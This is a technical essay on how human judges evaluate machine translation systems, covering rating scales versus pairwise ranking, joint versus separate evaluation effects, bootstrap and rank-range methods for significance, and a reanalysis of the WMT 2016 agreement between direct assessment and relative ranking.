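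Their strongest result is that ratings on a scale with only a few points can put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge senses quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5, but the form accepts only whole numbers, so the judge rounds up. X's outputs are all worth 2.9, so they get 3s. Half of Y's outputs are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. X is better on average, by 2.9 to 2.6, but Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3. Rounding up adds less than one point to a rating, so it can reverse the order of two systems only if their true averages are less than a point apart. Competing systems are often that close. On DA's 100-point scale, the effect is negligible.

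Drawing on a proof by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that combining different judges' ratings also requires assuming that the judges agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same two scores. Standardising each judge's scores doesn't guarantee this, because a judge who finds the outputs nearly equal ends up with the same spread of scores as one who sees large differences between them.

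WMT's version of DA does fairly well in this analysis because it has a continuous scale and the reference translation shows all the judges what a top score looks like. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also recommend a reference for the worst possible output, which the DA screen lacks. They consider independence safe to assume because WMT hires translators, but that conclusion seems hasty. For example, a hospital might refuse to use any system that reversed the meaning of a dosage instruction once in a thousand sentences, and the person judging its outputs might well agree.

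#### The experiment with stories

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested their theory on 90 crowd workers. Each worker read 25 short stories side by side: five by people and five from each of four sizes of the language model GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). The workers did not know which were which. They then estimated the chance that one writer was better than another, the method Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose to replace ratings. Finally, the workers rated one story by each writer from 1 to 5.

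| First and second writer | Estimated chance that the first is better | First writer's lead in average rating |
|---|---|---|
| babbage, ada | 69% | 0.64 |
| curie, babbage | 63% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci, curie | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
| ada, human | 42% | −0.82 |
| human, davinci | 54% (not significant) | −0.39 |

Earlier work led Ethayarajh and Jurafsky to expect each model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat ada, and people and davinci to tie. The estimated chances matched all five expectations, and the ratings matched two. The researchers concluded that the ratings misrepresented the workers' preferences.

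The evidence is weaker than that. Both methods put the four models in the same order. They differ over the human writers, who are level with davinci in the estimates but fall between babbage and curie in the ratings. The estimates drew on five stories per writer and the ratings on only one, so the ratings are probably less certain. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reply that, for differences of the size they observed, all their tests had a nearly 100% chance of reaching significance at the 0.001 level. But two of the differences were not significant even at the 0.10 level, so this cannot be true of them.

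The estimates are also odd. The workers gave babbage a 69% chance of being better than ada, but gave ada a 42% chance of being better than the human writers. This gives the human writers a smaller advantage over ada than babbage had, even though the workers put the human writers level with davinci, which is two sizes larger than babbage. This is possibly because Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cut the human stories to the length of the longest machine story, which may have removed some of the endings.

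The theoretical argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't test direct assessment against relative ranking. The workers gave their ratings after reading the stories side by side, and nobody compared individual outputs as relative ranking judges do.

### Seeing an output alone or beside another

So far, we have assumed that each judge has a fixed opinion of each output. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed that which of two things people value more can depend on whether they see them together. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and say how much they would pay. Some saw both of these dictionaries and others saw only one.

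| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Condition | Like new | Torn cover |
| Average offer from students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Average offer from students who saw one | $24 | $20 |

Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B, while those who saw only one offered more for A ($24 versus $20). That $4 gap could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was significant (p < 0.001). All the students answered in dollars, so the reversal came from whether they saw the dictionaries together or separately, not from the kind of answer they gave.

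Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Students who see only that dictionary therefore base their price mostly on the cover. The number looks small when they also see a dictionary with 20,000 entries.

If this is right, making the difficult quality easier to evaluate should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound, but only half learned that most players' distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

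| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the students who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc model. With the range, both groups preferred the player with the better sound.

For translation, the hypothesis predicts that isolated scoring will favour fluent systems and side-by-side judging will favour accurate ones. Readers can notice a clumsy sentence without a comparison, but a missing qualification or a slightly wrong term is easier to overlook until another output gets it right. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) mentions a similar pattern in teaching, where students gave higher ratings to slick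 lecturers with little to say than to duller ones who covered the material in depth. The psychologist Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge delivery on its own, but need to compare lectures to judge how much each one covers.

An experiment on automatically written text fits the prediction. Belz and Kow, in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, asked linguistics students to judge how ten systems referred to people in Wikipedia articles. One group rated single texts from 1 to 5. The other saw each text beside the original article and used a slider to show which was better and by how much. Both groups judged fluency and clarity (how easily a reader could tell who was who).

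For clarity, the ratings found significant differences between 19 of the 45 pairs of systems, and the side-by-side judgments found 26. For fluency, the ratings found 27 and the side-by-side judgments 24. Clarity was apparently harder than fluency to judge in isolation. The pattern was less clear in their experiment on weather forecasts. There, side-by-side judging found about ten more significant differences for clarity and nine more for readability, out of 55 pairs, but it also used many more judgments.

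Reversals should be milder in DA than with the dictionaries, because a DA judge can compare each output with the reference translation and with outputs rated earlier. Hsee and colleagues note that people who rate items one after another can remember the earlier ones and compare new ones with them.

Knowing the range of possible scores can have a large effect on ratings. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on the applicant's mark in an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the range of marks gave an applicant with 1,100 an average of 5.1 and one with 1,400 an average of 5.8. Among students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible mark and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. A DA judge who has already seen good and bad translations is closer to the students who knew the range.

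The effect of seeing options alone has replicated more reliably than the effect of seeing them side by side. In 1998, Hsee found that people who saw one serving of ice cream would pay more for 7 ounces in an overfilled cup than for 8 ounces in an underfilled one. Those who saw both preferred the larger serving. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of the 1998 experiments with 403 people. In all three, people who saw one option valued the lesser one more. The opposite preference among people who saw both was weaker than in 1998 in one experiment and indistinguishable from zero in another. The evidence is therefore stronger that isolated judges overlook some qualities than that showing them two outputs fixes the problem.

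People who judge systems side by side may instead make too much of small differences. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argued that people who see several options together exaggerate how much differences of degree, such as selling 160 books instead of 80, will affect their happiness. Anvari and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments and reproduced the book-sales result. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

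Hsee and colleagues argue that neither comparing options side by side nor judging each alone is always right. In their example, a shopper compares two loudspeakers and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better. At home there is nothing to compare it with, so the buyer can't hear the advantage but sees the ugly box every day. Readers of translations usually have only one version too. This is a good argument for judging style in isolation, since a difference that no reader would notice hardly matters. But it is a poor argument for judging meaning that way, because a mistranslated dose can harm a patient even if nobody notices the mistake.

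### Different questions

Ratings and comparisons can disagree even when a judge has firm opinions, because the two methods can ask different questions. WMT's direct assessment judges rated only meaning, while its relative ranking judges could weigh meaning against fluency as they liked.

Suppose system P scores 80 for meaning and 60 for fluency, and system Q scores 70 and 90. P ranks first if only meaning counts. A judge who gives fluency a weight of w and meaning a weight of 1 − w prefers Q if 30w is greater than 10(1 − w), that is, if w is above a quarter. If most RR judges give fluency more weight than that, RR ranks Q first however many judgments the organiser collects. The result also depends on who the judges are, because a panel that gave fluency less than a quarter of the weight would rank P first.

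The case for asking only about meaning is that readers who don't know the source language can notice clumsy wording but not wrong meaning, so a meaning score gives them information they lack. It also measures the same thing from one panel to the next, unlike an overall verdict in which the weights given to meaning and wording are unknown.

People who use translations generally want them to be both accurate and readable, and somebody has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object to averaging separate scores for different qualities, because that assumes each quality matters equally. They would also have judges state an overall preference. This seems reasonable if the judges resemble the eventual readers. But for a legal contract or a medical leaflet, accuracy should probably get much more weight than a casual judge would give it.

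Ratings and comparisons can each ask about one quality or several. Belz and Kow's side-by-side judges used one slider for fluency and another for clarity. In cESA, a rating of 85 or above requires both "complete meaning transfer" and "perfectly natural" wording, and the lower bands also combine accuracy and naturalness. If a system ranks differently under DA and cESA, the cause may therefore be cESA's broader question rather than the extra outputs on the screen.

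## How is it tested whether a difference in rank is real?

Any ranking of systems depends partly on chance, because two systems of nearly equal quality might have changed places with other segments or judges. A swap between a DA ranking and an RR ranking means little if a second round of DA could easily have produced the same swap. Organisers measure the role of chance mainly by resampling their data many times to see how much the ranking changes, or by testing the difference between each pair of systems.

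### The bootstrap

The best way to find out how much a result depends on chance would be to repeat the contest many times with new segments, but that is too expensive. The bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*, imitates those repeats by treating the collected data as if it were all the data the organiser might have collected.

Take the earlier example in which system A led system B by 4.6 points on average. Write A's lead on each segment on a slip of paper, which gives seven slips with −2 and three with +20. Then:

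1. Draw ten slips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some slips will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the ten numbers.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 averages and drop the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The rest span a 95% interval for A's lead.

A redraw with two +20s has an average of 2.4, and one with five has an average of 9. A stays ahead if the redraw includes at least one +20, and the chance that it includes none is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The 95% interval runs from −2 to 11.2, which includes zero, so ten segments don't quite establish that A is better. With 100 segments in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 2.6 to 6.6, which is entirely above zero and would establish A's lead.

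The bootstrap draws only from segments already in the sample. If the ten segments had happened not to include A's three big wins, every redraw would have favoured B.

### Rank ranges and clusters

The same idea works for a whole ranking. For the official relative ranking of 2016, Bojar and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with replacement from the judgments and ran TrueSkill on each one. For each system, they dropped the top and bottom 2.5% of its ranks across the samples, and the remaining ranks formed its rank range. WMT puts systems whose ranges overlap in the same cluster and regards them as tied.

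Here is an invented contest between five systems. The table shows how often each system took each place in 1,000 samples.

| System | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Birch | 0 | 812 | 177 | 11 | 0 | 2–3 |
| Cedar | 0 | 179 | 702 | 119 | 0 | 2–4 |
| Elm | 0 | 9 | 121 | 870 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Fir | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 5 |

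Birch came fourth in 11 samples, but these are among the 25 worst ranks that the organiser drops, so its range stops at 3. The organiser drops Elm's nine second places in the same way. Birch, Cedar and Elm all have 3 in their ranges, so they form one cluster. Ash and Fir are each alone in a cluster, so the published result would be Ash first, then a three-way tie, then Fir.

Rank ranges and clusters come from Koehn (2012), *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*. Koehn tried two ways of computing a range, the bootstrap and a sign test on each pair of systems. The sign test tests whether one system won their direct comparisons more often than expected by chance. For example, a system that is significantly worse than 2 others, significantly better than 9 and indistinguishable from 3 has a range of 3–6, because at least 2 and at most 5 systems are ahead of it.

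To see which was better, Koehn simulated contests in which the true order was known. Each simulated system got a true average quality between 0 and 10, and its outputs varied at random around that average. Simulated judges ranked five outputs at a time. The table gives averages over 400 contests with 15 systems. A miss is a system whose true rank fell outside its range.

| Pairwise judgments | Range width, sign test | Misses | Clusters | Range width, bootstrap | Misses | Clusters |
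|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 0.8% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.4% | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 5.4 | 0.7% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.3% | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 0.9% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1% | 5.3 |

The bootstrap's ranges are much narrower, and they still miss less than the 5% of the time the procedure allows. The sign test does badly partly because it uses only direct comparisons. Fifteen systems make 105 pairs, so 10,000 judgments leave about 95 for each pair.

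Even the bootstrap needs a lot of data. WMT had about 13,000 judgments for French to English in 2012, and the bootstrap put 14 of the 15 systems in one cluster. Koehn estimated that, with 15 systems like these, it would take about 12,000 judgments to find significant differences for half the pairs of systems and 350,000 to find them for 90% of the pairs.

### Testing one pair at a time

For the DA trial in 2016, Bojar and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each pair of systems, the same test they used to screen the crowd workers. They published the results as grids that show which systems scored significantly higher than which others. When two systems tied for adequacy, they used fluency scores to separate them in a further grid.

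The test takes the difference between two systems' scores on each segment and ranks these differences by size, ignoring which system won. It then adds up the ranks separately for the segments each system won. If the systems are equally good, the two sums should be close.

In this test, the rank sums for A and B are almost equal, although A's average is 4.6 points higher. The seven 2-point differences in B's favour share ranks 1 to 7, so each counts as 4, and B's sum is 28. The three 20-point differences in A's favour share ranks 8 to 10, so each counts as 9, and A's sum is 27. With 100 segments in the same proportions, the sums would be 2,565 for A and 2,485 for B. That difference is far from significant, whereas the bootstrap would show a clear lead for A.

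DA ranks systems by their average scores. Bootstrapping the average difference tests this directly, while the Wilcoxon test tests something slightly different. However, a few extreme scores, such as an accidental zero, barely affect the Wilcoxon test. The two methods usually agree unless the differences are as lopsided as they are here.

Both tests work better when the two systems' scores are for the same segments, because a hard segment lowers both scores and subtracting one from the other removes this effect. If the two systems' scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.6 across segments, the organiser would need 2.5 times as many segments to get the same precision without pairing. If the scores are for different segments, the analyst has to use an unpaired test, such as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks both systems' scores together in one list.

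### What to redraw

The bootstrap gives the right amount of variation only if the items it redraws are independent, and pairwise judgments aren't. In 2016, each RR screen produced an average of about 17.5 pairwise judgments, counting those copied for identical outputs. If one system's output on a screen is gibberish, it loses to the other four, so one bad translation produces four losses. A bootstrap that redraws single judgments treats those losses as independent evidence.

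If m judgments share a source and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 4 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The true standard error is √1.9, or 1.38, times the bootstrap estimate, so the bootstrap intervals are about 28% too narrow. Resampling whole screens avoids this.

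Koehn redrew judgments one at a time, although the ten judgments from each simulated screen were dependent, as on real screens, because they compared the same five outputs. The ranges still missed less than 5% of the time, so ignoring this dependence probably did little harm by itself to WMT's results. But the simulation left out other kinds of dependence. Several screens may show the same segment, segments from one document share a topic and vocabulary, and a judge who dislikes one system's style may mark it down on every screen.

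The right unit to redraw depends on what the organiser wants to claim. Redrawing segments shows whether the ranking would hold for other, similar segments. Segments from one document tend to succeed or fail together, so a claim about other documents requires redrawing whole documents. To test whether other judges would agree, the organiser has to redraw the judges, keeping or dropping all of a judge's work together.

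A drawback of redrawing large units is that there may be very few of them. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, had 307 segments from 23 documents. They redrew documents for their main result because redrawing segments would have understated the uncertainty. But only two of the documents were literary, and a redraw of two documents picks the same one twice half the time, which provides almost no information about literature in general. For results on each type of text, they redrew segments instead, so the literary intervals show only how the ranking might vary with other passages from the same two works.

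### Many pairs, and ties that don't carry over

A test at the 5% level finds a false difference between two equally good systems one time in twenty. Five systems make ten pairs, and if all five are equally good, the chance of at least one false difference is about 29%. With 15 equally good systems, about five of the 105 pairs will show a false difference on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 105 pairs would need a p-value below about 0.0005. Many real differences go undetected at such a strict threshold.

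Another difficulty is that two systems can each tie with a third, meaning that the difference isn't significant, and still differ significantly from each other. In the invented contest, Birch finished above Cedar in 82% of the samples and Cedar finished above Elm in 88%. Both pairs are ties, because a two-sided test at the 5% level requires 97.5%. But Birch finished above Elm in 98.2%, which is significant. No division of the systems into tied groups can express all three results.

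WMT puts systems in the same cluster if a chain of overlapping rank ranges connects them, even if their own ranges don't overlap. In the 2012 French-to-English contest, LIMSI won 63% of its comparisons and had a rank range of 1–3, while JHU won 41% and had a range of 12–14. They were in the same cluster only because the ranges of other systems filled the gap between them. Calling them "tied" is misleading, and a study that counts only swaps between clusters could overlook a real disagreement about them.

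Two systems can also have overlapping ranges when the difference between them is significant, as Birch and Elm do. Their ranges overlap because Cedar sometimes finishes ahead of Birch and sometimes behind Elm, so Birch and Elm can each come third. Without Cedar, Birch would have come second and Elm third in 982 of the 1,000 samples. After trimming, their ranges would be 2 and 3, which would put them in different clusters. Whether WMT calls Birch and Elm tied therefore depends on a third system, although the evidence about the two of them does not change.

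A similar mistake is to treat two systems' scores as different only when their error bars don't overlap, which is a much stricter test than the 5% level. If the scores are independent and each has a standard error of 1 point, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 points apart, but a difference of 2.8 points is significant at the 5% level.

### Why the bootstrap misjudges near-ties

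A deeper problem with using the bootstrap for ranks is that its redraws vary around the observed scores, while real repeats of the contest would vary around the true ones. This matters little for the difference between two scores, but it matters more for ranks, because an arbitrarily small change in a score can move a system up or down a place.

Suppose Oak and Pine are exactly equal, but Oak was lucky and leads by 1.5 standard errors. In fresh contests, each would come first half the time. But the redraws come from data in which Oak already leads, so Oak comes first in 93% of them. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the typical lucky lead shrinks along with the standard error. A lead of 1.5 standard errors is as likely with a million segments as with a thousand. When the two systems are equal, the percentage of redraws that Oak wins is equally likely to be near 5%, 50% or 95%.

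In *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, Hall and Miller (2009) proved that the bootstrap is unreliable in this way whenever the items being ranked are tied or nearly tied. In their example, five items are equally good, but one scores a standard error better than its true value by chance, while the other four score exactly their true values. Over new contests, the lucky item's rank would average 3, with a variance of 2. Over the bootstrap's redraws, it averages 1.95, with a variance of 1.4, so the bootstrap ranks the item too high and understates the uncertainty.

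Their remedy is to draw smaller samples, which is called the m-out-of-n bootstrap. Samples of m items from the original n are noisier, so a system that leads by luck comes first less consistently. Oak comes first in 93% of full-size samples, but in 81% of samples with 35.5% of the data and 68% of samples with 10%. The disadvantages are that small real differences also start to look like ties and that the analyst has to choose m.

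Hall and Miller applied both versions to a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by exam results. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95% intervals that were more than 14 places long on average. With samples of 35.5%, a figure they chose with their own tuning method, the intervals were 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

The problem gets worse as the number of tied systems grows. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, show that the chance that a bootstrap range contains the true rank can fall towards zero. If 100 systems are equal, all of them are joint first, but one with an exactly average score would get a rank range of roughly 9 to 92, which excludes first place. Even if any rank from 1 to 100 counted as a fair description of a system among 100 equals, the range would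 still leave some of those ranks out.

How much this matters for WMT is less clear. In Koehn's simulations, the ranges missed the true rank only 2% to 3.4% of the time, and fewer than 1% of the cluster assignments were wrong. But the simulated systems had random qualities between 0 and 10, so there were no exact ties and few large groups of near-equals. Averaging over all the systems could also hide higher error rates among those close in quality. The clusters are probably more reliable than the individual ranges, because a chain of overlapping ranges tends to keep near-equal systems together even when some of the ranges are too narrow.

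### Ranges built from differences

Mogstad and colleagues avoid the problem by never bootstrapping a rank. They bootstrap the differences between scores, which behave well even at a tie, and work out the possible ranks from those. To find the range for one system:

1. Calculate its score difference from every rival, and the standard error of each difference.
2. Redraw the data. See how far each difference has moved from its original value, measured in standard errors, and record only the largest movement.
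3. Repeat this many times and find the number c that 95% of the recorded movements stay below.
4. Give each difference an interval of c standard errors on either side.
5. Count the rivals that are clearly better (w) and clearly worse (b), meaning that the interval excludes zero.

With p systems in the contest, the range is:

w + 1 to p − b

Recording the largest movement accounts for testing many pairs at once. All the intervals are correct together in 95% of contests, and whenever they are, the range must contain the true rank, no matter how many systems are tied.

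In the invented contest, Birch leads Elm by about 2.1 standard errors. That is above the usual threshold of 1.96 for a single pair, but the threshold c is about 2.44 for four rivals and equally precise scores. Birch is therefore clearly worse than Ash, clearly better than Fir and not clearly different from Cedar or Elm, so its range widens from 2–3 to 2–4. Cedar and Elm also get 2–4. If an organiser wants all five ranges to be right together, c must cover all ten differences, which raises it to about 2.73.

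Mogstad and colleagues illustrate the method with five American areas, ranked by how far children from poor families rise in income. Trenton is third with a score of 0.433. It is clearly behind Linton (0.608) and clearly ahead of Albany (0.331), but it can't be separated from Gordon (0.443) or Jordan (0.413), so its range of ranks is 2–4. Jordan's score is much less precise than Trenton's, so its range is 2–5.

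The formula in step 5 is the same as the one in Koehn's sign-test method, which did worse than the bootstrap in 2012 because its ranges were so wide. In the earlier example with 15 systems, w was 2 and b was 9, so both methods give a range of 3 to 6. Mogstad and colleagues add the correction for testing several differences at once. A modern version for RR could also make fuller use of the data than the sign test, because it could use differences between strengths from a model such as Bradley–Terry, which also draws on indirect comparisons. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) develops ranges of this kind for data in which people compare several items at a time. For scores, *csranks* (2024) describes a free R package for the calculation.

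Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009) proposed a different solution in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*. Normally, any rival with a higher score moves a system down a full place, however small the margin. Their method smooths this jump, so that a rival with almost the same score counts for a fraction of a place. The analyst has to choose how much to smooth, which the method of Mogstad and colleagues doesn't require.

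### Do two rankings differ by more than chance?

All these methods concern a single ranking. To compare DA with RR, an analyst can resample both sets of data, rank the systems by each method and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Repeating this 1,000 times gives an interval for tau. If both methods used the same segments, each resample should select the same segments for both; otherwise, the analyst should resample them separately.

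That interval isn't enough to show that the methods disagree, because two rankings by the same method also have a tau below 1. Koehn's simulations can be used to estimate how far below. With 15 systems and 10,000 judgments, the Expected Wins formula put 13.1% of the pairs in the wrong order. If a pair has a probability p of coming out wrong, two independent contests disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at least p, since p is at most a half, and its average over all pairs is largest if p is the same for every pair. Two contests would therefore disagree on between 13% and 23% of pairs, for an expected tau of 0.54 to 0.74. With 50,000 judgments, 6.4% of the pairs came out wrong, so the expected tau is 0.76 to 0.87.

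So a tau of 0.7 between DA and RR could mean that the methods disagree, or that they agree perfectly and the contest was small. The analyst needs a baseline from the same data. One way to get it is to split the segments at random into two halves and rank the systems four times, by DA and by RR in each half. Then compare:

- the tau between the two DA rankings
- the tau between the two RR rankings
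- the tau between DA in one half and RR in the other

All three comparisons involve different segments and the same amount of data. If the two methods' rankings differ only by chance, the third tau should be about the average of the first two. A single random split can also give an unusual result by chance, so the analyst should repeat the split many times and average the results.

A little algebra shows what this measures. For systems X and Y, let p now be the probability that DA puts X first when it has half the data, and q the same probability for RR. Two DA rankings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two RR rankings with probability 2q(1 − q), and a DA and an RR ranking with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves:

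(p − q)²

If DA ranks system X above system Y 90% of the time and RR does so 60% of the time, two DA rankings disagree about the pair in 18% of cases and two RR rankings in 48%, an average of 33%. A DA ranking and an RR ranking disagree in 42%. The extra 9 percentage points (0.09) are the square of the 0.3 gap between the two methods' probabilities. This squared gap is close to 0 for a pair that both methods order almost at random, and close to 1 for a pair that they reliably put in opposite orders. Twice its average over all pairs is the amount by which the tau between DA and RR falls below the average of the DA–DA and RR–RR taus.

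To test whether the shortfall could be due to chance, the analyst can bootstrap it by resampling the segments or documents with replacement and repeating the splits on each sample. All copies of a document must go into the same half, because otherwise the halves share data and agree more than they should.

If the two methods had different judges, splitting the segments would make any difference between the judges look like a difference between the methods, because both DA halves reflect the tastes of the DA judges and both RR halves those of the RR judges. Repeating a method in full with new judges of the same kind gives a better baseline but costs more. Kocmi and colleagues' trial of ESA included a second round of MQM, which agreed with the first no more often than ESA did. Without that second round, a reader might have attributed ESA's four discordant pairs to the change of method.

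Kim and colleagues report a bootstrapped tau, although they compared two versions of ESA, not DA with RR. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations by nine machine systems and a human translator. Some documents came from one system. Others combined segments from several systems, so the terminology or level of politeness could change from one sentence to the next. If showing judges whole documents makes them consider consistency, the mixed documents should have scored lower, but they didn't.

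The rankings from the two kinds of document had a tau of 0.778, with 5 discordant pairs out of 45. Redrawing the documents 10,000 times gave a 95% interval of 0.539 to 0.911. The average tau was 0.737, lower than the original, probably because each redraw adds random variation to the variation already in the data. Tau was 0.78 for news, 0.64 for social media and 0.56 for literature, but the intervals overlap so much that the differences may be due to chance.

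Kim and colleagues attribute the five reversals to systems that were nearly level in the documents by a single system. Their average scores support this for only some of the pairs:

| Pair | First system's lead, single-system documents | First system's lead, mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Wenyiil | 0.05 | −0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, human | 0.19 | −0.70 |
| CommandA-MT, Claude 4 | 1.34 | −0.68 |
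| IRB-MT, GemTrans | 2.33 | −4.24 |
| IRB-MT, Yolu | 5.88 | −0.54 |

The first two pairs were almost level. But IRB-MT was in a higher cluster than GemTrans in the documents by a single system and in a lower one in the mixed documents. It is hard to explain this reversal as a swap between nearly equal systems, unless the tests used to form the clusters resampled segments and so made the differences look more certain than they were.

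Kim and colleagues compare their tau with a conventional threshold of 0.667, which doesn't reflect how noisy this contest was. A better baseline could be computed, because two translators scored every translation in each condition and the scores are public. An analyst could rank the systems twice from the single-system documents, using one translator's score for each translation in the first ranking and the other's in the second. The tau between these rankings could then be compared with the tau between a single-system ranking and a mixed ranking, each also built from one score per translation. If the two taus were about the same, there would be no evidence that mixing the documents had changed the order. If the first were much higher, the reversal of IRB-MT and GemTrans would be worth examining further.

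## Did the two methods agree when the same translation systems were judged both ways?

The two methods mostly agreed. In 2016, WMT judged 63 entries both ways, and the two rankings put 92% of the pairs in the same order. Most of the other pairs were so close that repeating the direct assessment could easily have reversed them too. The clearest exception is a Russian-to-English system that came fifth under direct assessment and ninth under relative ranking, probably because its translations kept the meaning but read badly, and the direct assessment ranking was based only on meaning.

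### The 2016 trial

That year's news translation contest covered 12 directions, to and from English for Czech, Finnish, German, Romanian, Russian and Turkish. Researchers ranked outputs in all 12, which took 939 hours, according to WMT, and produced the 569,287 pairwise judgments behind the official results. Crowd workers did the direct assessments, which covered all six directions into English but only one from English, into Russian. Graham reports that there were too few workers for the other languages.

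The seven shared directions account for 265,021 of the pairwise judgments and all 168,000 usable DA scores for adequacy. Both methods covered the same systems in six of these directions. For Czech to English, the researchers also ranked six systems from a side contest that the crowd workers never scored, so only the other six systems can be compared.

The trial changed the judges, the criterion and the sentences as well as the method. *Results of the WMT16 Metrics Shared Task* (Bojar, Graham and colleagues, 2016) lists direct assessment (DA) by researchers as planned but not done, so the judges were different people with different training. The criterion changed from overall quality under relative ranking (RR) to adequacy alone under DA. RR was limited to sentences of up to 30 words and DA had no limit, so a system that handled long sentences badly could rank lower under DA for that reason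 alone.

Any of these differences could make the two rankings diverge. Agreement is therefore more impressive than if only the method had changed, but disagreement is harder to interpret.

### How many pairs changed places

Bojar and colleagues measured agreement as the Pearson correlation between the systems' TrueSkill strengths and their average standardised adequacy scores. They published every system's score under both methods but did not count the pairs of systems that the two methods ranked in opposite order. The correlations in this table are WMT's, and the other results are new calculations from the published scores.

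| Direction | Systems | Pearson r | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau | Discordant pairs expected between two rounds of DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 6 | 0.997 | 1 of 15 | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| German to English | 10 | 0.964 | 2 of 45 | 0.91 | 3.7 |
| Finnish to English | 9 | 0.996 | 3 of 36 | 0.83 | 3.1 |
| Romanian to English | 7 | 0.920 | 1 of 21 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Russian to English | 10 | 0.961 | 6 of 45 | 0.73 | 2.6 |
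| Turkish to English | 9 | 0.988 | 1 of 36 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| English to Russian | 12 | 0.975 | 8 of 66 | 0.76 | 6.5 |
| All seven | 63 | – | 22 of 264 | 0.83 | 21 |

The correlations are a poor guide to how well the orders match. Romanian to English has the lowest correlation, but the two methods order only the bottom two systems differently, and WMT's official results treat those two as tied. The correlation is low because the gaps between systems differ across the two methods. Under relative ranking, the top three systems have strengths of 0.58, 0.38 and 0.10, so the second is closer to the first. Under direct assessment, they score 0.129, 0.044 and 0.025, so the second is much closer to the third.

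Russian to English has almost the same correlation as German to English but three times as many discordant pairs. The Russian to English correlation depends heavily on ONLINE-F, an anonymised online service that both methods put far behind the rest. The published scores give an r of about 0.95 with all ten systems, slightly below WMT's own figure, and 0.78 without ONLINE-F. Removing a system by the company PROMT as well raises r to 0.97. PROMT's system is involved in four of the six discordant pairs.

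Removing a last-placed system that scored far below the rest doesn't always reveal a disagreement between the two methods. Czech to English had an even weaker last-placed system under both methods, and the correlation (r) is still 0.98 without it.

### How many reversals chance would produce

Most of the 22 reversals are between systems that WMT calls tied because they are in the same RR cluster. The two methods disagree on 15 of the 62 pairs within a cluster (24%), but on only 7 of the 202 pairs in different clusters (3.5%). If the systems within each cluster were exactly equal, the methods would disagree on about half of the 62 pairs, so they seem to agree to some extent even about tied systems.

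The DA scores have noise of their own, which is easy to estimate roughly. Standardised scores have a standard deviation of about 1, so if each system has n scores, the standard error of the difference between two systems' averages is:

√(2 / n)

Russian to English had an average of 3,704 scores per system, which gives a standard error of 0.023. English to Russian had only 1,326, which gives 0.039. These standard errors are probably a little too small, because the calculation assumes that all the scores are independent. Workers who passed the checks supplied an average of about 230 usable scores each, so one worker with unusual tastes could affect many of a system's scores.

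The last column of the table shows how often two rounds of DA would be expected to disagree with each other, estimated from these standard errors. If two systems' DA scores differ by one standard error, and that is the true difference, a new round of DA would put the same system ahead with probability 0.84. Two new rounds would disagree about the pair with probability 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 0.27. Adding up these probabilities for all 264 pairs gives 21 expected disagreements. DA and RR disagreed on 22 pairs.

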